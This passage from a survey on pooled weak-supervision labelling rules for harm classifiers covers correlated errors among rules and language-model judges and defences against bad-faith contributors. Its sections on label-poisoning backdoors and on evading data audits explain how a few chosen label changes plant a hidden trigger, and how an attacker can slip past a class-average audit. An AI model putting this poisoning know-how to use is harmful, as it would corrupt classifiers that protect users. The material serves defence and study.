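A pool of 125 rules has 7,750 possible pairs, so the threshold for selecting pairs matters. With 100 rules and 10,000 examples, fitting a model with every pair takes about 45 minutes, while selecting the important pairs takes 15 seconds. Ratner and colleagues recommend lowering the threshold until just before the number of selected pairs rises sharply. On a task about chemicals and diseases, this raised F1 by 0.7 points, but adding more pairs eventually made the labels worse.

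These methods can also be hard to use in practice. When Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski tested several label models in *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (2021), Snorkel's popular open-source version did not let users declare dependencies. The triplet methods failed to reach a stable answer when the researchers included dependencies.

Votes alone may not show whether rules agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. If most of the pool uses the same keyword list, the list's errors look correct and the independent rules look unreliable. Finding pairs of related rules works best when such pairs are a small part of the pool.

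### Removing duplicates and limiting each contributor's weight

A simpler defence is to remove near-duplicates before estimating anything. Comparing the rules' code will catch a pasted keyword list, but it may miss two differently written programs that call the same model. Recording each rule's dependencies would help catch those.

Comparing votes has the opposite problem, because accurate rules also agree. Two independent rules that are each 97% accurate agree on 94% of examples, which is more than the original 70% rule and its edited copy do. A filter that removed one rule from any pair with over 92% agreement would discard one of the accurate rules and keep the copy. When harm is rare, almost all rules agree on almost all messages, so the comparison would have to focus on messages that at least one rule flags.

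Removing a copy can also reveal how little evidence the pool contains. In the earlier example, only two rules remain, and the triplet method requires at least three.

Another option is to give each contributor a single weight, for instance by merging each team's rules into one vote before combining votes across teams. A team that submits 50 variations of one rule then has no more influence than a team that submits the rule once. This fails if different teams submit the copies, and it undervalues a team with many good, unrelated rules. A contributor could also get around the limit by registering several times, though that is more a problem of bad faith than of accidental copying.

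### Using the text as well as the votes

WeaSEL, a method from Rühling Cachay and colleagues, uses the text of each example to help decide which rules to trust. It trains two neural networks together. The first takes the text and the rules' votes and gives each rule a weight for that example. The weighted vote becomes the merged label. The second network is the end classifier, which takes only the text. Each network trains to match the other's current output.

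At the start, the weights are nearly equal, so the merged labels resemble an unweighted vote. The end classifier then learns patterns in the text that fit those labels. Rules whose votes fit the patterns gain weight, which improves the labels for the next round. The weights must be positive, so the method can ignore a bad rule but can't reverse its votes. Performance collapsed when the researchers allowed negative weights.

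One test used short biographies of professors and teachers. One rule always gave the correct occupation. Another assigned occupations at random, in proportion to how common each was, and the researchers included up to 2,000 copies of it. Snorkel and the triplet methods had a ROC AUC near 0.5, no better than guessing, regardless of the number of copies. WeaSEL did about as well as a classifier trained on the true labels, which had a ROC AUC of 0.967.

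However, no method that uses only votes could have passed this test. The perfect rule and the random one agree no more often than chance, so nothing in their votes shows which is right, even if the copies are labelled as copies. The test mainly shows the value of using the text. In a related test with independent random rules, the older methods failed once there were three random rules, while WeaSEL handled ten before its performance declined.

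Random votes are also easier for WeaSEL to reject than a copied keyword rule would be, because the end classifier can't predict random votes from the text but can easily learn to recognise a list of keywords.

A test on film reviews is more realistic. It started with 12 rules, one of which voted "positive" when a review contained "excellent" and otherwise abstained. The researchers then added up to ten copies of a version that voted "negative" instead of abstaining. A contributor of safety rules could make the same error by recording every failure to match as a "safe" vote. As copies were added, WeaSEL's F1 held steady, while the older methods' scores fell quickly.

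WeaSEL also had the highest F1 on four of five benchmark tests without planted rules. With 175 rules for Amazon reviews, it scored 86.6, compared with 84.2 for a classifier trained on majority votes and 80.5 for one trained on Snorkel's labels.

The method depends on the text containing clear signs of the true label. If swearing is easier to recognise than a veiled threat, the two networks could end up agreeing on swearing. They can also settle on a useless answer if training continues too long. The researchers prevented this by stopping training when performance on a small labelled set was best. The film review and biography tests used 250 labelled examples each, too few to include a rare harm unless someone deliberately chose examples of it.

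When no labelled examples are available, the researchers advise changing a setting so that WeaSEL spreads its weight over more rules. This avoided useless answers on their ordinary datasets, but it slowed or worsened learning in the test with copied random rules, where only one rule should have received any weight.

### Rules written by language models

Teams increasingly have language models write their rules, which is another source of similarity. *ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared human-written rules with rules from Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. The table shows averages per rule for three of the paper's six tasks, using its simplest prompt.

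| Task | Author | Rules | Coverage | Conflict | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in YouTube comments | People | 10 | 17% | 7.5% | 83% |
| Spam in YouTube comments | Codex | 9 | 59% | 49% | 65% |
| Spam in text messages | People | 73 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | 97% |
| Spam in text messages | Codex | 8 | 82% | 26% | 90% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | People | 5 | 24% | 4.5% | 70% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | Codex | 6 | 89% | 33% | 60% |

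Codex's rules voted far more often but were less accurate on these tasks. Their coverage was high partly because they didn't always abstain when they should have. One rule labelled a YouTube comment as spam if it contained a word such as "subscribe", "like" or "watch", and as not spam otherwise, even though the prompt had described how to abstain.

The effect on the merged labels was mixed. Across five merging methods, average accuracy on YouTube comments fell from 81% to 73%. Average F1 on text messages rose from 0.12 to 0.62, largely because the human rules had covered only 40% of the messages.

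Huang and colleagues regard conflicts between rules as useful information for the label model. That is true if the rules' errors are independent, but they did not measure whether they are. The errors may not be independent, because one model wrote all the machine rules with little randomness in its output. Some of their other prompts included keywords from the human rules, so the new rules could partly duplicate the old ones. If several teams gave similar prompts to the same model, they could submit near-copies without sharing code.

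Newer systems filter the rules they generate. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* describes one that combines keyword rules from GPT-4.1 with small trained classifiers. The system uses a few labelled examples to remove any rule less than 90% as accurate as the best of its type, and compares new rules with accepted ones to avoid repetition. On news articles, the merged labels from its 60 rules had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.65 for 216 rules from an earlier system.

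This supports choosing rules carefully over collecting as many as possible, although the two systems also use different kinds of rules. Filtering may not remove shared errors either. For YouTube spam, the newer system trained its classifiers on samples of the same 18 labelled comments, so one unusual comment could mislead many classifiers at once.

### Whether different language models make the same mistakes

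Teams pooling their rules might use language models from different companies as labellers to get independent opinions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this idea with 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies.

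*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an overlap of 87% on legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

With only two labels, "harmful" and "safe", any two models that are wrong about a message give the same wrong answer. What matters is how often they are wrong about the same messages. Researchers often summarise this as a number of effective votes:

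effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. If errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and every vote counts in full. If they are identical, ρ is 1 and the whole panel is worth one vote. The number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand models would be worth at most 2.5 votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models that judged the logical relation between pairs of sentences. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models that chose the better of two AI answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping.

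| Source | Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models with 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of models and prompts | 0.36 | 2.6 |

Effective votes measure how much independent evidence a panel provides, but they don't directly predict its accuracy. Kohli's panel was right on 72% of items, while independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method did slightly worse than a majority vote, at 70.7%, so estimating each model's error rates did not improve accuracy.

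Using one model per company doesn't make the models' errors independent. Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, and the number of effective votes fell to 1.9. The three most similar pairs in the full panel all came from different companies. *SynthAVE* found that model family made a bigger difference, with an error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, so a new family added more than a new prompt did. Its panel also outperformed every individual model, which shows that a panel with few effective votes can still be useful.

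Hossain and colleagues' results on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about the safety of AI answers, are closer to harm detection. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 agreed with the reference labels only 71% of the time on average, and their error correlation was 0.60. In some of these shared "errors", the models may have followed a different standard from the one behind the labels.

Adding five small, weaker open models to a panel of six leading models raised accuracy on the same safety data from 67.3% to 71.3%. The mixed panel had 3.1 effective votes. On a general test of answer quality, the three leading models scored higher by themselves (93.3%) than the mixed panel did (91.5%).

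Small models can also err in opposite directions when they moderate content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%. These averages don't show whether OLMo caught the harmful messages that Llama missed, which matters because a pool needs at least one labeller that catches them.

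### Measuring shared errors with gold labels

With gold labels, one can check directly which labellers get the same examples wrong. Hossain and colleagues used this information to rank examples by how well supported their labels were, giving less weight to agreement between labellers with similar errors. This worked well when many labellers failed on the same examples. When the errors were concentrated in a smaller group, counting only support from outside that group worked better. In that case, the average correlation could fall while the majority's decisions got worse, so a low average doesn't prove that a panel is safe.

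No single method was best in both situations, so the researchers used a small labelled sample to choose one. On eight datasets that tested factual accuracy, this procedure selected a plain majority vote every time. Kohli also found that weights based on measured correlations were unstable, beating a majority vote on one dataset and doing worse on another.

Hossain and colleagues' procedure needed only 100 labelled examples per dataset. For a rare harm, a random sample of that size could show which rules raise the same false alarms, but probably not which rules miss the same harmful messages.

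## Rules contributed in bad faith

Rules can share errors by accident, but a contributor can also create errors on purpose and choose where they fall.

Some contributors may bias their rules in their own interest without wanting the pool to fail. A company that sells a chatbot might write a rule that is lenient toward its own product's answers. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, note a similar problem in online reviews, where firms have an incentive to post good reviews of their own products and bad reviews of their rivals'. If the pool gives credit for each accepted rule, a contributor might also submit hundreds of trivial ones, such as a rule that votes "safe" on the message "ok". These rules are accurate but add nothing, and they make their author look reliable.

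A saboteur wants the classifier to fail, perhaps only on one kind of message. For example, a scammer could join the pool under a false name and contribute a rule that labels the scam's messages as safe.

If the rules are public, an outsider who wants to evade detection can read them and reword a message until none of them match. Vetting contributors doesn't prevent this, because the outsider doesn't need to contribute a rule.

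### Why a high accuracy score doesn't protect the pool

Suppose a pool labels 100,000 messages, and one contributor's rule votes on 10,000 of them. The rule is right on 9,950 but votes "safe" on the other 50, which all advertise a fake service for recovering stolen cryptocurrency. Its accuracy is 99.5%. If no other rule votes on those 50 messages, a label model that starts from even odds of harm gives each a 0.5% probability of being harmful, and the end classifier learns to label the scam safe.

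The label model can't detect the problem because it estimates a rule's accuracy from its agreement with other rules. This rule is right on every message that other rules also label, and it is the only rule that labels these 50 messages.

A few honest votes might not be enough to correct the labels. A 99.5% accurate rule has a weight of 5.29, while a 90% accurate rule has a weight of 2.20, so two 90% rules could both vote "harmful" and still be outweighed by a single 99.5% rule.

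The damage is also hard to see in overall scores. Mislabelling 50 of the 100,000 messages lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. If 500 of the messages are harmful, missing the 50 scam messages lowers recall by 10 percentage points, which a team might attribute to ordinary difficulty. The team would see that the classifier misses all of the scam messages only if it measured recall for that type of scam separately.

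An honest author could write the same rule by mistake, perhaps while trying to protect a legitimate recovery service from false alarms. The votes would be identical, so whoever runs the pool should check for damaging votes whether or not they suspect bad faith.

### How many dishonest labellers a crowd can tolerate

Most research on hostile labellers concerns crowdsourcing, where the labellers are people. A crowd can in theory produce good answers even if most of its members are dishonest, provided some trusted judgement is available. Steinhardt and colleagues consider a crowd in which an unknown share of members rate items reliably. The others can do anything, including collude with full knowledge of how the reliable raters behave. The trusted judgement comes from a manager who wants to pick out the best items and rates some of them personally.

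The method works because reliable raters roughly agree with one another. If 20% of the crowd is reliable, those raters form a group with similar ratings, and there can be at most five separate groups of that size. The manager's own ratings show which group to trust. They are essential when less than half the crowd is reliable, because dishonest raters could copy the honest group's pattern of ratings but apply it to different items. The crowd's ratings alone would then not be enough to tell the groups apart.

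Let β be the share of items the manager wants to pick out, and ε the acceptable loss in their average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the theorem requires 1/(βα³ε⁴) ratings from each rater and 1/(βε²) from the manager. Neither number grows with the size of the crowd, but both grow as the items become rarer. If the items are harmful messages at a base rate of 0.05% and ε is 0.1, then 1/(βε²) is 200,000, so the manager's share of the work would no longer be small.

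Without trusted ratings, honest labellers generally need to be in the majority. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) proposes a method that works even if the dishonest workers collude perfectly, but it needs at least n/2 + 2 honest workers in a crowd of n. That allows 18 dishonest workers out of 40, but only three out of 10. The method detects them by looking for a majority whose errors are unrelated to anyone else's. If exactly half the crowd is honest, the votes can be equally consistent with either half being the honest one.

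That guarantee works best when most workers label most tasks. Ma and Olshevsky (2020) drop this condition in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*. Their method estimates each worker's reliability in rounds and discards the most extreme values each time, so a few bad workers can't pull the estimates far. When tasks are assigned at random, it tolerates about 1/(2 log log n) of the n workers being bad. This share shrinks towards zero as n grows, but so slowly that it is still about 16% for 10 billion workers.

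Ma and Olshevsky added corrupted workers to 17 real datasets, and their method made the fewest errors on 16. On several large datasets, it still worked when about half the workers were corrupted. Other methods did better on some of the datasets when no workers were corrupted, so the protection can reduce accuracy somewhat.

The method in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) requires more than K² honest annotators, where K is the number of possible labels. With two labels, five honest annotators could in principle be enough, no matter how many others are dishonest, if the crowd includes one annotator known to be trustworthy.

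| Source | Tolerated bad actors | Trusted help | What honest labellers must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Any share below 100%, at rising cost | A manager rates some items | They make independent errors and rank items roughly as the manager does |
| Kleindessner and Awasthi | Just under half | None | They are better than chance and equally accurate on every task |
| Ma and Olshevsky | About 16% for 10 billion workers; about half in some experiments | None | They make independent errors and are equally accurate on every task |
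| Traganitis and Giannakis | All but five, with two labels | One trusted annotator | They are better than chance and make independent errors |

### What happens in simulations

Common methods for weighting labellers can make sabotage worse. In *Confident in the Crowd*, Burke and Klein (2021) simulated 40 ordinary workers who were right about 60% of the time, five experts, and up to 40 saboteurs who were right about 15% of the time. A weighted majority vote became less accurate than a plain majority vote when saboteurs made up about 30% of the crowd. It weighted workers by how often they had agreed with past results, so saboteurs who swayed those results probably gained weight while honest workers lost it. The best methods, which estimated the probability of each label, stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35% of the crowd.

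Workers who collude do more damage than workers who answer at random. Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023), in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, added enough fake workers to four real datasets to supply half of all labels. Dawid and Skene's method withstood fake workers who answered at random, because it estimated that they were unreliable. Its accuracy fell sharply on all four datasets when the fake workers all gave the same randomly chosen answer to each task.

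Giving less weight to the workers who answered the most tasks helped consistently against the colluders. But in simulations without colluders, it lowered accuracy if the busiest workers were also the best. Ueda and colleagues point out that, without true labels, it is usually impossible to know which situation applies.

### Why rules are harder to correct than people

These results assume that honest errors are more or less random. A tired worker might miss one scam message and catch the next, and another worker's vote could correct the mistake. But a labelling rule makes the same mistake on every matching message, so collecting more of its votes doesn't correct it.

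Kleindessner and Awasthi's proof also works if the honest workers' errors are merely uncorrelated with everyone else's. Some rules might meet this condition, but more than half of the pool would have to, and honest rules that use the same keyword list would not.

Rules also differ from workers in how the items they vote on are chosen. Steinhardt and colleagues assign items to raters at random, so a small dishonest minority would usually supply only a small share of the votes on any item. Whoever writes a labelling rule decides which messages it votes on. Even if only 1% of a pool's rules are malicious, they could cast all the votes on one kind of scam. Tolerating a malicious share of 45% therefore offers little protection unless the share also stays within that limit for each kind of harm.

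WeaSEL's success against random rules is a poor guide to how it would handle sabotage, because a saboteur's votes would follow clear patterns in the text. Aggregation methods designed for the worst combination of errors don't assume that rules err independently, but they still need limits on how often each rule is wrong.

Engineers can check a rule's behaviour much more thoroughly than a worker's, because they can read the rule's code and run it on any message.

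### Planting a hidden failure by changing labels

A few wrong labels can do a lot of damage if an attacker chooses them well. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) studies backdoors, which are hidden failures that occur only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker in this study changes only labels, as a dishonest annotator could, while most backdoor attacks also alter the training examples.

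The main tests used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes. Changing 1,000 labels, or 2%, made the trained model give the attacker's chosen answer on 99.4% of the test photos containing the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary photos fell only from 92.4% to 90.7%, so checking overall accuracy would have given little warning of the attack.

The attack's success depended on which labels were changed and how much of the training data the attacker knew. When Jha and colleagues picked the 1,000 labels at random from one class, the attack worked only 16% of the time. Carefully chosen labels worked 63% of the time when the attacker had access to 40% of the training data, and 16% of the time with access to 20%. The people running a pool could therefore make the attack harder by not showing contributors the training messages, unless those messages are already public.

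A keyword rule would be a clumsy way to carry out this attack, because changing 1,000 hand-picked labels would take something like a list of the examples, which a reviewer would probably notice. A rule that calls a contributor's private model is more worrying, because reviewers can't see the reasons for its votes. The changed votes would still have to outweigh the other rules' votes. Jha and colleagues tested only images and did not merge labels from several sources, so their success rates may not apply to pooled rules.

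### How well audits find corrupted labels

One way to find corrupted labels is to compare each example's label with those of similar examples. The result depends on how the audit measures similarity. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) used Jha and colleagues' method to corrupt 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10. In one test, the attack made the model mistake dogs for cats.

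The audit had a ROC AUC of 0.546, barely better than guessing, when it used a model trained on the corrupted labels to measure similarity. That model had learned to group the mislabelled photos with their new class. When the audit instead used a public image model that had not been trained on those labels, its ROC AUC was 0.967.

A second audit, which compared each photo with the average photo of each class, ranked fewer correct labels among the most suspicious. To find 90% of the corrupted labels, it also had to discard 69 correctly labelled photos when the attack turned trucks into deer, and 2,082 when it turned dogs into cats. An older defence called SPECTRE discarded 8,555 correctly labelled photos in the truck test. In the dog test, it had not found 90% of the corrupted labels even after removing half of every class.

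Dey and Islam then retrained the model on what remained. The table shows how often the attack worked before and after the class-average audit.

| Attack | Without the audit | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks become deer | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Cars become trucks | 99.4% | 24.6% |
| Cats become dogs | 94.4% | 24.4% |
| Dogs become cats | 94.7% | 24.3% |

Some of the remaining error is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on correct labels also mistook 6% of the dogs with the trigger for cats. But most of the error has another cause, so the audit left a serious weakness in three of the four tests.

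A better detection score did not always mean a safer model. In the dog test, a different method had a slightly higher ROC AUC than the class-average audit (0.959 vs. 0.951). But after the same number of deletions and retraining, the attack worked 67% of the time with that method and 26% with the class-average audit. ROC AUC measures the whole ranking, but an audit deletes only the examples at the top.

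An attacker who knew about the class-average audit could avoid it almost completely by changing only labels that it would accept. The class-average audit found 1.4% of these changed labels, while the simpler audit based on similar photos found 58.5%. Avoiding the class-average audit weakened the attack, but cleaning the data then helped little. After cleaning, the attack still worked 22% to 24% of the time, about four or five percentage points less than with no cleaning.

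Comparing similar examples may work less well against a bad labelling rule. These tests changed the labels of individual photos, many of which closely resembled correctly labelled ones. The 50 scam messages in the earlier example would resemble one another and all have the same wrong label, so the audit might not flag them.

### Using weak supervision as a defence

Weak supervision can also help find corrupted labels. *WeDef* (Jin, Wang and Shang, 2022) trains a text classifier using only the names of the classes or a few seed words, such as "good" for positive reviews. The classifier isn't trained on the labels being checked, so an attacker can't influence it by changing them. *WeDef* treats a label as suspicious if the classifier predicts a different one.

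The classifier doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is right 80% of the time and 5% of the labels are corrupted, keeping only the examples where its prediction matches the label cuts the corrupted share to about 1.3% and keeps 77% of the data. WeDef then uses the examples it kept to recover some that it wrongly rejected, and trains another classifier to recognise features that corrupted examples share.

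In one test on film reviews, the attacker inserted chosen sentences into 5% of the reviews and relabelled those reviews as positive. WeDef reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 19.7%, close to the 14.1% for a model trained on clean data. Accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed. In a similar test on news articles, the success rate fell to 5% when WeDef started from a good weak classifier, but was still 89% when it started from a crude one based on two seed words per class.

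To use WeDef, the people running a pool would have to get the seed words from someone they trust, because an attacker who supplied them could corrupt the check. WeDef also can't detect attacks that leave every label correct.

Using a classifier to find bad labels is also harder when harmful examples are rare. A classifier that is 80% accurate would disagree with roughly 20,000 of 100,000 correct labels. Reviewers could not read all of those examples, and deleting them automatically could remove many of the few harmful ones. Reviewers might do better to check only the disagreements that involve a new rule or a high-risk category.

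### Practical defences for a pool

Limits on the share of bad actors mean little if the pool's operators can't tell how many separate contributors it has. In a pool with 40 honest contributors, a saboteur with 41 accounts has a majority. Verifying each organisation makes this much harder and lets the operators remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious. It does little to stop a well-known company from contributing rules that favour its own product, or someone from stealing a contributor's account.

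Limiting each contributor's influence helps when rules written in good faith vote on the same messages as the malicious rule. If the pool treats no rule as more than 90% accurate, two good-faith rules rated at 90% can outvote the malicious rule that labels the cryptocurrency scam harmless. But where the malicious rule is the only one that votes, the limit only raises the estimated probability that the message is harmful from 0.5% to 10%.

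Requiring votes from two contributors would close that gap, but the pool would lose examples of harms that only one team knows how to recognise. A compromise would be to count a "safe" vote only if a second contributor supports it, while still accepting a single "harmful" vote. Safe messages are plentiful, so losing some usually matters little. Reviewers would still need to check the single "harmful" votes, because a contributor could use them against a competitor.

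The most direct defence is to merge the labels with and without each contributor's rules and read the messages whose labels change. In the scam example, removing the malicious rule would leave the 50 messages with no label. They would be easy to miss among 100,000 messages, but sorting the changes by type of harm would group them. To look for self-interested rules, reviewers could sort the changes by the product each message mentions.

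Trusted test items work best when they are chosen to test a particular rule. A random sample of 1,000 messages has a 61% chance of containing none of the 50 scam messages. But if the malicious rule is the only one that votes on a set of 500 messages, including those 50, a reviewer who reads 50 of the 500 at random can expect to find five scam messages and will almost certainly find at least one.

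The test items should also be secret. Steinhardt and colleagues have the manager rate items only after everyone else has finished, so that dishonest raters can't adapt to the manager's ratings. A pool can do the same by choosing its test items after contributors submit their rules. Crediting contributors for improvement on these items, rather than for each accepted rule, would also remove the reward for trivial rules.

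Burke and Klein warn that a one-off test can miss later changes in a worker's reliability. A rule with fixed code avoids this problem unless it calls an outside model or downloads a word list. In that case, the pool's maintainers would have to keep their own copy of the model or list, or repeat the test whenever it changes.

Quarantine means running a new rule without counting its votes. It suits data programming because the classifier trains on stored examples, so engineers can see every label the rule would change before the classifier learns from any of them. They would have to repeat this check for each new batch of data, since a phrase that triggers the rule might appear there for the first time.

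SpamAssassin exempts new rules from its three-day check because the check would delay them. A narrower exception for a pool of labelling rules could be to count an urgent rule's "harmful" votes immediately, at a low weight, but hold back its "safe" votes until someone has reviewed them.

### Whether to publish the rules

Publishing rules makes them easier to check but also easier to evade. Redwood's weapon rule abstains when a passage contains a food word, so someone who had read it could add "bread" to a violent sentence. The end classifier may still catch that sentence, because it learns from other words in the text. But an outsider can learn from the rules which harms the training labels may have missed.

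Open rules attract reviewers with different interests. A company has little reason to look for rules that are lenient toward its own product, but its competitors have a reason to. But outside review isn't enough if corrections don't reach users, which is what happened with SpamAssassin's date rule.

The attacker who avoided Dey and Islam's audit shows that publishing details of the defences carries a clearer risk. Traganitis and Giannakis also assume that dishonest annotators can't see the honest ones' answers, but anyone with access to the honest rules could reproduce their votes.

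A reasonable compromise is to let verified contributors read one another's rules but keep the test items and audit details within a small group. Wider publication makes most sense for rules that are hard to evade even when people know about them. A scammer who learns that a rule counts victims' complaints still has to stop the victims from complaining, whereas avoiding a keyword takes a few seconds.

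Even rules that only contributors can read may not stay secret for long. Each team added to the pool makes a leak more likely, and a saboteur who joins can read all the rules from the start.

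## How well rule-trained classifiers detect harmful content

Few researchers have tested labelling rules on harmful content, even rules from a single team. Two studies apply labelling rules to abusive comments. Some studies test one step of the process on harmful content, such as merging human raters' votes. Others test rules on different material, such as spam and contract terms. No study seems to cover fraud.

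Google's tests don't establish how well rule-trained classifiers detect harmful content, because Bach and colleagues worked on topics, products and unspecified events. *SALUS* doesn't either, because its rules detect faulty database queries. The examples of weak supervision in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) use language models instead of hand-written rules.

### Labelling rules for abusive comments

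In *Cheap Learning*, Castro-González, Chung and colleagues (2024) used rules to find personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. One rule flagged comments that contained a word from a list of abusive terms. Two others used a program that scores how positive or negative a text sounds. Another flagged comments longer than 9,500 characters, because some people paste the same insult until they reach the 10,000-character limit.

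The keyword rule voted on 36% of comments, but only 12% of the comments in the dataset are attacks. If both figures describe the same mix of comments, at least two-thirds of the rule's votes were wrong.

The merged rules did better than every other method in one test, with a macro-F1 between 0.7 and 0.8. Attacks made up half of the training comments in that test, but only the natural 12% of the test comments. When the training comments also had the natural mix, the best method was fine-tuning a small pretrained language model on up to 1,024 gold labels. GPT-4 scored about 0.8 without any training examples.

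This is weaker evidence for data programming than it first appears. The researchers say they fitted the rules' weights to gold labels, so they didn't test whether a label model can work without gold labels. They also applied the weighted rules directly to the test comments and never trained an end classifier. Some of the "rules" were judgements by the dataset's annotators, and those judgements presumably also determined the gold labels.

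Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, merged the rules' votes on two datasets with Snorkel's label model, then trained a simple end classifier on the resulting labels. On HateXplain, a hate speech dataset, this classifier was right 58.4% of the time, compared with 69.8% for one trained on gold labels.

On CivilComments, a dataset of comments of which about 10% are toxic, the classifier trained on rules came closer to the one trained on gold labels, with an F1 of 0.223 against 0.251. But both performed poorly. At that rate of toxicity, the scores imply that each classifier caught only about a fifth of the toxic comments. A stronger end classifier might have done better with either set of labels.

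Research on cyberbullying offers less direct evidence. The method in *Cyberbullying Identification Using Participant-Vocabulary Consistency* (2016) starts with a few phrases that experts consider typical of bullying. It then looks for more by estimating how much each user harasses others and how strongly each phrase indicates harassment. The researchers hid some known phrases to see whether the method would find them. They also read the phrases it ranked highest. These checks don't measure how many bullying messages the method would miss.

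Keyword rules for bullying may also transfer poorly between platforms. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) found that cyberbullying datasets share little of their vocabulary, and that words with similar meanings can indicate bullying in one dataset and harmless text in another.

### Labelling text by where it came from

A cheaper approach is to label a text by its source. *A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (Yoder, Diab and colleagues, 2023) labelled posts from white supremacist forums and organisations as white supremacist, and posts from comparable places, such as political discussion groups on Reddit, as not white supremacist.

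Forum members also chat about computers and other ordinary subjects, so the researchers filtered the posts. They removed very short ones and used a program to sort the rest into 30 topics. One researcher then read 20 posts from each topic, and the team kept the six topics with the most white supremacist content. The final set had about 119,000 white supremacist posts and 159,000 neutral ones. The researchers also counted a further 88,000 posts from anti-racist sources as not white supremacist.

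Yoder and colleagues tested the classifier on three datasets in which people had labelled individual posts from the same kinds of site. Testing it on more posts labelled by source could have been misleading, because it might have learned to tell one website's style from another's. Averaged over the three datasets, ROC AUC was 83.2 out of 100 when the classifier was trained on source labels, 81.4 when trained on hand labels and 86.0 when trained on both. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap between the first two is too small to show with confidence which labels work better.

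Source labels had a clearer advantage on datasets the classifier had not trained on. For each of the first three columns below, the hand labels came from the other two datasets. The last column covers quotes from printed propaganda and other offline material.

| Training labels | Tweets, 55% white supremacist | Forum posts, 7% | Tweets, 2% | Offline propaganda, 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 55.2 | 82.0 | 84.7 | 68.5 |
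| Source labels | 71.0 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 85.1 |
| Both | 70.0 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 89.2 |

An earlier classifier, trained only on the first set of hand-labelled tweets, scored 89.1 on the propaganda, far above the 68.5 for the combined hand labels. The earlier classifier used a larger language model, which may explain part of the difference. The hand-labelled datasets also define white supremacy differently, which may be another reason. The first includes hate speech against minority groups, while the other two mostly treat hate speech as a separate category. Combining labels with different definitions may have lowered the classifier's score, and pooling rules with different definitions could have the same effect.

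The study gives each post one label based on its source, so there are no conflicts between rules to resolve and no accuracies to estimate. It therefore supports training an end classifier on noisy labels, but it doesn't test a label model. In a pool, a post's source could be the basis for one rule among many.

### Harmless mentions of minority groups

Hateful posts often mention minority groups, so a classifier can learn to treat any mention of those groups as hateful. To counter this, Yoder and colleagues added the anti-racist texts, which mention the same groups in positive contexts.

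The researchers measured the effect on 762 test sentences that mention minority groups without expressing hatred. Some are neutral or positive, and others quote hate speech to criticise it. Accuracy was 60.5% when all the "not white supremacist" examples were neutral, and 69.2% when some were anti-racist. Adding anti-racist examples reduced false alarms from about 301 to 235, which is still nearly a third of the sentences. It also lowered the average ROC AUC on the other four datasets from 84.3 to 82.8.

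Labelling rules can make this kind of bias much worse. Shin and colleagues divided the comments in each dataset into two groups by a demographic attribute. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the groups in the share of comments the classifier flagged and in its recall.

| Dataset | Training labels | F1 | Gap in share flagged | Gap in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Gold labels | 0.251 | 8 | 9 |
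| CivilComments | Rules | 0.223 | 56 | 55 |
| CivilComments | Corrected rules | 0.047 | 3 | 3 |
| HateXplain | Gold labels | 0.755 | 24 | 12 |
| HateXplain | Rules | 0.590 | 17 | 13 |
| HateXplain | Corrected rules | 0.687 | 7 | 4 |

On CivilComments, classifiers trained on the rules and on gold labels had similar F1 scores, but the gap between groups in the share of comments flagged was seven times as large with the rules, at 56 percentage points. The rule-trained classifier therefore flagged at least 56% of the comments in one group, although only about 10% of all comments are toxic.

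Shin and colleagues attribute the bias to rules that work well for one group and poorly for another. Their correction uses the triplet method to estimate each rule's accuracy in each group. If a rule is clearly worse for one group, the correction matches each comment in that group with a similar comment in the other group and copies the rule's vote on the matched comment.

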